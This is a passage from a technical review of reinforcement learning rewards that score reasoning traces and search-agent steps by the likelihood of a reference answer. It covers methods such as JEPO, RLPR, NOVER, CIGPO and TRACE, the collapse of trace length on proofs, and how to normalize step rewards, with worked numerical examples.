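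Training on the same MATH questions with the full worked solutions as references would test the last two explanations. If the traces collapsed, the cause would be the references, not the type of question. Putting neutral filler text before a short answer would then help separate the two explanations, because filler gives the network more time to compute but no reasoning to read.

### JEPO's better result on proofs

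In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that traces can help with proofs. They used JEPO, which averages over traces before taking the logarithm, to train 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models on about 58,000 proofs, with four traces per question.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say JEPO eventually overtakes supervised training, and attribute this to training about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues used batches of 128 questions for the smaller model and 64 for the larger one, compared with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower. But Tang and colleagues' models were also much larger, which could matter just as much.

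The comparison also differs slightly from that description. After a short initial phase, JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood than supervised training did for the same number of passes through the data, and its final likelihood was also higher. But each pass takes far more compute with JEPO, because the policy has to write four traces for every proof.

Most of JEPO's progress on proofs depended on training the policy to write the reference. When Tang and colleagues gave this part of the update a weight of 0.01 instead of 1, the 70-billion-parameter model improved much less in the same number of passes. When they removed it entirely, the likelihood levelled off at a worse value. They think a trace for a proof is usually a rough outline, so the policy still has to learn to turn it into a full text.

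It isn't clear that JEPO did better because of its reasoning. Tang and colleagues don't report how long the traces on proofs were. They point out that training on the same reference after many different traces adds variety, and this could reduce overfitting even if the traces contained nothing useful. A simple way to check is to give each proof a trace from a different question. If the proof's likelihood hardly fell, the benefit would have come from the variety.

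JEPO may also discourage long traces less than the plain log-probability does. One good trace in a group of four can keep the average probability high, so an occasional confident mistake lowers the reward less. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO on proofs, the traces were 34 tokens long for Llama and 14 for Qwen at the end of training, compared with 9 and 5 for the log-probability. The difference is small, and the likelihood was still about the same as with supervised training.

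Tang and colleagues also found that JEPO works badly on proofs if it averages the log-probability over tokens, although averaging made little difference to the plain log-probability reward. This is probably because dividing by the length before combining the traces changes how much each trace contributes, as well as how much each question counts.

### Why didn't RLPR's traces collapse?

Yu and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of a response and their reward, which is the mean token probability. For each question, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two across eight responses. It averaged −0.060 and was statistically significant for only 8% of questions.

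Chance alone would make about 5% of the correlations significant. But with eight responses per question, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.74 to count as significant, so the test would miss most moderate ones. The average correlation is more informative. If it covers the 100 questions that human annotators graded, its margin of error is about 0.07. This rules out a strong preference for short responses, but not a weak one, which could still add up over thousands of updates.

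However, their 7-billion-parameter model's responses grew steadily longer during RLPR training, so any such preference was too weak to shorten them.

The results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues help explain the difference. The formula matters on short answers: for the same Llama model on the same dataset, the correlation was negative when the reward used the logarithm and slightly positive when it didn't. But the formula can't explain the collapse on proofs, because with mean token probability as the reward, Llama's traces stayed at 320 tokens on MATH but fell to nine on NuminaProof. The type of reference made the difference here, and the most obvious explanation is the length of the references.

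The model that does the scoring also matters, as the warm start showed. Yu and colleagues tested responses from a trained reasoning model, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested a model before any such training. RLPR also used a formula without a logarithm and references that were probably much shorter than proofs, so its weak correlation doesn't contradict the collapse on proofs.

RLPR's clipping may also have kept its reasoning traces from shrinking. A long trace that does worse than no reasoning gets a reward of zero, which is about what an empty trace would get. So even if long traces are worse than no reasoning on average, dropping them would not raise the policy's reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the mean token probability without this clipping. Adding clipping to their runs on proofs would be a simple and useful experiment.

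### NOVER rewards brevity on purpose

*NOVER* (2025), which introduced the ranking by perplexity described earlier, adds an efficiency reward that deliberately favours shorter traces. A trace's efficiency reward is the share of the other valid rollouts that have both higher perplexity and more tokens than it does.

This term can still change which trace comes first. The next example weights the two rewards equally and gives every rollout some ranking reward, as the method does for open-ended tasks.

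| Trace | Tokens | Perplexity | Ranking reward | Efficiency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 100 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| K | 200 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| L | 300 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Trace L makes the reference most likely, but J gets the highest total because it beats K on both measures. For questions with one correct answer, the method can instead give the ranking reward only to the best trace. L would then win by 1 to 0.5.

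Another part of the method makes the ranking strongly favour long traces, which works against the efficiency reward. Before exponentiating, the method divides the average negative log-probability by 1 + log |t|, where |t| is the number of tokens in the trace. This is meant to reduce the length bias of perplexity, but the divisor is large. With natural logarithms, it is 3.3 for a ten-token trace and 7.0 for a 400-token one. The two traces therefore get about the same perplexity when a typical reference token has a probability of 0.30 after the short trace and only 0.08 after the long one.

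When training used only the ranking and a reward for correct formatting, some runs produced very long, garbled text, and in others the traces shrank, sometimes to just a keyword naming the subject of the question. *NOVER* attributes both failures to a mismatch between the changing policy and the separate copy of the model that scores the references. The large length factor could also have contributed to the very long traces.

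Updating the scoring copy every 100 steps helped a good deal. The full method, which also includes the efficiency reward and gives no reward for badly formatted responses, reportedly trained for over 200,000 steps without either failure. Since the method combines these changes, the result doesn't show that rewarding brevity is safe on its own.

### When is a short trace a sign of bias?

A reward is biased toward brevity if, among traces that lead to equally good answers, the shorter ones score higher. To test for this, a trainer could take only the responses that humans marked correct and measure the correlation between length and reward within each question. Yu and colleagues have suitable data, but the correlation they report mixes right and wrong responses.

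On short-answer mathematics, the early dip in trace length looks like a bias, because reasoning helps there. Llama scored 14% on MATH after supervised training without traces and 43% after training with the log-probability reward. A reward that shortens traces on such questions works against accuracy, even if the effect is temporary.

On proofs, the collapse looks more like a correct response to the reward. If reasoning doesn't make the reference text more likely, the reward provides no reason to keep it. Comparing the average log-probability over traces with the logarithm of the average probability helps to check this. The two are equal only if every trace gives the reference the same probability. *RLP* (2025) notes in its proof that this happens, for example, when the model ignores the trace or always writes the same one.

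Kwiatkowski and colleagues report both quantities, using 32 traces to estimate the average probability. For Llama on proofs, training with the sequence probability left the 470-token traces almost unchanged, and the two quantities were then −1.2859 and −1.2850 nats per token. On MATH, they were −1.97 and −1.32. So even before the collapse, the choice of trace made little difference to the probability of a typical proof token.

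But a trace that doesn't help predict the reference proof might still help the policy write a correct proof of its own. A theorem can have several good proofs, and a trace that leads to a different one makes the reference less likely. On proofs, both Kwiatkowski and colleagues and Tang and colleagues measured only the likelihood of the reference, so their results can't show whether traces help in this way.

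On two datasets in *NOVER*, a model trained on the reference text was less accurate than the original model prompted to reason. The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter model on general reasoning questions, excluding those whose reference was only a number, a word or a single sentence, and used another model to grade the answers. On one dataset, accuracy was 27.5% after supervised training on the references, 31.2% when the original model was prompted to reason, and 38.2% with NOVER. On the other, the figures were 45.2%, 57.6% and 61.8%.

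These answers aren't proofs, and the supervised runs used only 2,000 examples per dataset, so the same may not hold for NuminaProof. Grading a few hundred proofs written with and without a long trace would show whether the collapse made the policy's proofs worse.

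## What changes when the reward is computed after every step?

A model that searches the web before answering may take dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them helped. A trainer can instead score the reference answer after every step and reward the step for the change. Write ℓₖ for the reference's log-probability after step k, and ℓ₀ for its log-probability after the question alone. The reward for step k is then

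rₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁

In most of this research, a step is a *turn*, in which the policy writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a search query, then receives the result. Training reinforces the text the policy wrote in that turn, usually using a mix of the turn's reward and a reward for the final answer.

### What cancels within a rollout

Subtracting the reference's log-probability before a step from its log-probability after the step removes any wording effect that is the same at both points, as a no-reasoning baseline does. Suppose the policy has to look up how long a tank takes to fill. Its chance of answering correctly is 5% at first, 10% after it finds the tank's volume and 80% after it finds the flow rate. The step rewards are log 2 = 0.69 and log 8 = 2.08, as long as the share of its right answers that use the reference's wording, "8 minutes", stays the same. The effect of extra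 tokens in a long reference also cancels if they are equally hard to predict before and after the step.

The rewards add up to the total gain, because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = ℓ_T − ℓ₀

where T is the number of steps. A policy therefore can't raise its total just by adding pointless steps. Clipping negative step rewards to zero, as RLPR does for whole traces, would remove this protection, since a policy could lose and regain the same ground and earn the gain again each time.

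The first step's reward is its score minus the starting score ℓ₀, the no-reasoning baseline. Rollouts share this baseline, so it cancels when a trainer compares their first steps. From the second step on, each rollout has its own previous score, so subtracting it changes the comparison.

### What a step reward still contains

Wording cancels only if the step doesn't affect it. Suppose the policy next checks its calculation using seconds instead of minutes. Its chance of being right rises from 80% to 90%, but the share of right answers that read "8 minutes" falls from 50% to 10%. The reference's probability therefore drops from 0.40 to 0.09, and this useful step gets a reward of −1.49. If the policy then converts the result back to minutes and that share rises to 90%, the conversion earns 2.20, although it makes a right answer no more likely. The two rewards add up to 0.71, but each is badly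 wrong for its step.

Long references also still tend to produce larger gains than short ones, unless the trainer averages per token.

Earlier steps also limit the reward available to later ones, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. If the reference's log-probability starts at −4 and the first search raises it to −0.5, all later steps together can add at most 0.5.

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2026) uses a related reward that doesn't add up in this way. It measures how much the policy's reasoning so far raises the log-probability of the rest of a model solution, compared with the same prompt with that reasoning masked. This removes the advantage of text that is likely whatever comes before it. But every step is compared with the masked prompt instead of the previous step, so a good first step can also raise the rewards of later steps.

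### Gains that dwarf the final reward

Combining step gains with a reward for the final answer requires putting them on a common scale. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose which documents to read before answering HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. The gain for reading a document is the increase in the reference's log-probability, summed over tokens, under a frozen copy of the original model.

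The gains averaged about 8 nats and ranged from −17 to +29. The final answer earned an F1 score between 0 and 1, which measures word overlap with the reference, or −2 if its format was wrong. (Elsewhere Dou reports average totals of only 2.1 to 4.1 nats per rollout, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 8 per turn. The gains are much larger than the F1 scores on either figure.)

Suppose two rollouts each read one document, with gains of 8 and 12, and only the second then answers correctly. The next table shows the four rewards normalized by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, first with all four in one pool and then with gains and F1 scores in separate pools.

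| | Gain, rollout 1 | Gain, rollout 2 | F1, rollout 1 | F1, rollout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 8 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| One pool | 0.55 | 1.36 | −1.06 | −0.86 |
| Separate pools | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If F1 scores and gains were normalized in one pool, training would discourage the correct answer only because F1 scores are smaller than gains. Dou therefore normalizes the two separately and gives the gains a weight that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training. The weight has to be applied after normalization, because dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it.

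Scoring gains in separate pools treats a gain of a given size as equally impressive at any turn, however much headroom remains. It also discards the absolute size of the gains. In the table, the first rollout's document makes the reference about 3,000 times as likely, yet it gets a score of −1 because the other document did better. Gains of 8.0 and 8.1 would get the same scores as gains of 8 and 12.

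Dou reports an F1 of 0.518 after 200 training steps. Training on the final reward alone peaked at 0.430 and then collapsed until every output had the wrong format. But each method was run only once, with only two rollouts per question, and no experiment separates the effect of the normalization from that of the step rewards. In a preliminary run that pooled the rewards and clipped gains at ±0.5, only 2% of outputs were correct. The gains were several nats, so clipping them at that limit made most of them identical.

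### Comparing turns with the same number

In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) argue that a trainer shouldn't pool different turns either, because the first search tends to produce the largest gain. They compare each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other rollouts of the same question.

Suppose first searches gain 0.3 on average and second searches gain 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each position and equal numbers of both. The pooled mean is 0.2 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.14, so an average first search scores +0.71 and an average second search scores −0.71. A second search that gains 0.15 is better than average for its position but still scores −0.35, so training would discourage it. It would score +0.5 if it were compared only with other second searches.

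The gain is a difference between two geometric mean probabilities. A constant wording effect multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so it scales the gain by that factor, but dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

The method assumes that rollouts of the same question are in similar situations at the same turn. Chen and colleagues measured this similarity by the word overlap between rollouts. It was 0.86 at the first turn but 0.42 at the fifth, hardly more than the average of 0.38 between turns at different positions. Comparing rollouts at the same turn is therefore well founded early on but doubtful by the fifth turn.

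Headroom still distorts the comparison at each turn, because a rollout that has already raised the reference's probability has less room to raise it further. Suppose one rollout raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and then confirms the answer, for gains of 0.8 and 0. Another goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.9, for gains of 0.1 and 0.7. Normalizing the gains across these two rollouts at each turn gives the first scores of +1 and −1, and the second −1 and +1. Both rollouts' scores sum to 0, although the first found the answer a turn earlier. The original gains also have equal sums, 0.8 for each rollout, but they don't penalize the first for confirming the answer.

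Few rollouts reach the late turns, so there is little to compare. If only one rollout reaches a turn, its normalized gain is zero. If two reach it with gains of 0.001 and 0.003, normalization changes these nearly equal gains to −1 and +1.

Chen and colleagues tested grouping by turn on IGPO, an earlier method that pools all turns together with the outcome. On questions that need several searches, the change raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 44.9% to 46.3%, compared with 46.0% for GRPO with no step rewards. On simpler questions, the average rose from 55.1% to 55.6%. Two further changes to how the method adds up and applies the gains brought the averages to 48.1% and 56.4%. Grouping by turn therefore seems to undo some of the harm from pooling, but by itself it barely beats leaving out the step rewards.

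### Scaling only the successful rollouts

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, compute the gain only once per rollout. Their policy reads a long document in chunks and keeps a short memory, and they score only the final memory, by how much it raises the reference's average log-probability. The same problem of scale remains, since gains are small on questions the model can already answer and large on harder ones.

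A correct rollout's reward is 1 plus 0.2 times its gain, normalized among the correct rollouts. Wrong rollouts get 0. With eight rollouts, every correct one gets at least 0.47, so the gain can never lift a wrong answer above a correct one. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference after minor clean-up, and this requirement also excludes the most extreme differences in wording.

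The method assumes that the gain is informative only when the answer is right, so a useful memory followed by a careless mistake gets no reward. When Han and colleagues also rewarded gains in rollouts with wrong answers, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

The weight of 0.2 gives less protection than it seems to. If all eight rollouts are right, their rewards are 1 plus 0.2 times the normalized gain, and GRPO then subtracts the 1 and divides by 0.2. The weight cancels, so the gain alone determines the advantages, even though the memories for these questions may differ only in wording. If only one rollout is right, Han and colleagues leave its gain unnormalized. This does no harm, because GRPO gives a single positive reward among zeros the same advantage whatever its size.

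With normalization, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% on CorpusQA, a test of combining evidence across documents, and 12.8% on LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations. Without normalization, it scored 16.1% and 11.6%. Training on the outcome alone gave scores of 16.4% and 10.0%, so normalization accounted for most of the gain over outcome-only training on CorpusQA, but not on LongMemEval.

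### Rewarding the share of the gap that a step closes

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to correct for headroom without comparing rollouts. They treat the distance between the reference's average log-probability and zero as a gap to close, and reward each step for the proportion by which it shrinks the gap. If ℓ̄ₖ is the average log-probability after step k, the gap is

dₖ = −ℓ̄ₖ + ε

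and the step's reward is log(dₖ₋₁ / dₖ). The small offset ε keeps the gap above zero. Halving the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, wherever it starts. These rewards also add up, to log(d₀ / d_T).

Suppose the average log-probability goes from −4 to −3, −0.5 and −0.1. The table compares several ways to reward the three steps.

| Reward | −4 to −3 | −3 to −0.5 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
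| Gain in geometric mean probability | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Raw gain divided by the gap before the step | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Log-ratio, no offset | 0.29 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Log-ratio, offset 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.64 | 1.10 |

The last step earns less than half as much reward as the first under raw gain, but four to six times as much under log-ratio. The log-ratio reward is larger for the last step because that step raises the typical token's probability from 0.61 to 0.90, while the first raises it only from 0.02 to 0.05.

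Dividing the raw gain by the gap has a similar effect, but the total reward then depends on the intermediate steps as well as the start and end points. A step from −0.5 to −0.1 gets a reward of 0.8, while the step back to −0.5 gets −4 because the gap is then only 0.1. With the log-ratio, the rewards for these two steps sum to zero.

### Does the log-ratio work better?

Tao and colleagues compared these rewards on 830 rollouts with 3,742 tool calls in total, using an offset of 0.001. They summed each rollout's step rewards and compared the totals with the reference's final average log-probability and the answer's correctness. They also tested how often the totals correctly ranked pairs of rollouts with similar starting scores.

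| | Raw gain | Gain divided by gap | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with final log-probability | 0.425 | 0.721 | 0.751 |
| Correlation with a correct answer | 0.603 | 0.680 | 0.713 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 97.3% | 93.1% | 98.2% |

The log-ratio does best on all three measures, but the test provides little evidence about credit for individual steps. Raw gains and log-ratios both add up to totals that depend only on the first and last scores, so dividing those totals differently among the steps would have given the same results. The two totals also rank rollouts of the same question in the same order, so the differences in the table come from comparing different questions.

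Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search a fixed collection of documents and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. GRPO with only a final reward reached 30.0%. Adding raw gains as step rewards raised this to 32.4%. Using gains divided by the gap instead gave 34.6%, and log-ratios gave 35.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the last two differ by only about seven questions. This is reasonable evidence that step rewards help and that correcting for headroom helps further, but it can't show which correction is better.

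Across four search benchmarks, the full method raised the average score from 29.5% to 34.0% for this model and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. It also spreads each turn's credit over a window of three turns, so a search gets some credit for a useful page the policy opens afterwards. With this smoothing, the rewards no longer add up exactly.

### When odd wording keeps the gap open

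Step rewards were attractive because a constant wording penalty cancels when a trainer subtracts one log-probability from another. The penalty does not cancel in the log-ratio, which divides one gap by another.

Suppose the reference is worded so oddly that its average log-probability stays at −1 even after perfect reasoning. The four scores in the example become −5, −4, −1.5 and −1.1. The raw gains are still 1, 2.5 and 0.4, but the log-ratios shrink (with the offset of 0.1 that Tao and colleagues give for training):

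| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.28 | 1.64 | 1.10 | 3.02 |
| Odd wording | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 1.45 |

The first step loses about a fifth of its credit, and the last loses about three-quarters. The decisive late step looks minor because the gap can't close, even though the policy did the same work in both cases. Total step credit for the question also falls by more than half. Normalizing step rewards within a question might have corrected this, but Tao and colleagues don't do so.

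An example from Tao and colleagues shows how hard this is to detect. One step raised the average log-probability from −5.12 to −1.57, and another, in a different state, raised it from −10.66 to −7.11. The raw gains are almost equal, but the log-ratios are 1.18 and 0.41. Tao and colleagues consider this difference desirable because the second step still leaves the policy far from the answer. They may be right, but if the second reference had wording that lowered every score by 5.54, the two steps would have been equally good, and the scores alone are not enough to rule this out.

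Easy wording causes the opposite error. If the average log-probability rises from −0.02 to −0.002, the typical token goes from 98% to 99.8% likely, which hardly matters. With an offset of 0.001, the reward for this change is 1.95, more than the reward for the step from −3 to −0.5. With an offset of 0.1, it is only 0.16. The larger offset is safer, but it works like a wording penalty of 0.1 on every reference, so it also reduces the reward for late steps that matter.

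How long the penalty for odd wording lasts depends on which model scores the reference. Chen and colleagues score with the current policy, which can learn the dataset's wording and so reduce the penalty. Tao and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model, so the penalty persists throughout training. When they used a copy from training step 200 instead, the result was about the same (36.1% against 35.6%).

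Tao and colleagues limit their claims to short answers. Wording penalties would probably be much larger for long references, since the proofs in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments stayed hard to predict even after training.

### When a document contains the exact answer

A search result can remove a wording penalty in a single step. Suppose the policy calculates that a tank takes 480 seconds to fill, which raises the average log-probability of "8 minutes" from −4 to −1. It then opens a page containing "8 minutes", which raises the average to −0.05. With an offset of 0.1, the reward is 1.32 for the calculation and 1.99 for opening the page, although the policy had already calculated the answer. Raw gains of 3 and 0.95 would be much more sensible here.

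In many search tasks, though, finding a page that names the answer is most of the work. One of Tao and colleagues' questions asks where a boxing match took place. Opening a match report that names the Jakarta Expo Boxing Hall earned +5.86, and searching for the name again on the same page earned nothing. In their five successful examples, the decisive turn earned between 5.4 and 6.4. (These look like raw gains, because with an offset of 0.1, a log-ratio of 6 would require an average log-probability of about −40 before the step.)

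A page can contain the reference answer without supporting it. A list of boxing venues might make "Jakarta Expo Boxing Hall" much more likely while giving no reason to choose it. A page that supports the answer in different words may receive a smaller reward.

Han and colleagues tested whether the gain separates good evidence from bad. They took passages from SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are phrases from the passage, and had another model write two false versions of each with the crucial facts changed. The gain nearly always ranked the true passage first, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.977, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.61. Similarity scores from embedding models reached only 0.71 to 0.73. But changing the crucial facts probably removed the exact wording of the reference answer from most of the false passages, so searching for that wording might have worked nearly as well.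 A harder test would keep the answer's wording in the false passages and reword it in the true one.

Even a page that supports the answer may not influence the policy. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, object that a policy can guess an answer from memory, search only to confirm it, and still earn rewards for progress. Their method scores the policy's next reasoning and search query twice, once normally and once with the retrieved text hidden, and rewards the difference in average log-probability. They normalize this reward separately from the outcome reward, as Dou does.

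This step reward doesn't use the reference answer, so the answer's wording and length can't distort it. But surface form could still matter. If a policy copies an unusual phrase from the page into its next query, that query becomes much harder to predict without the page, whether or not the phrase is useful.
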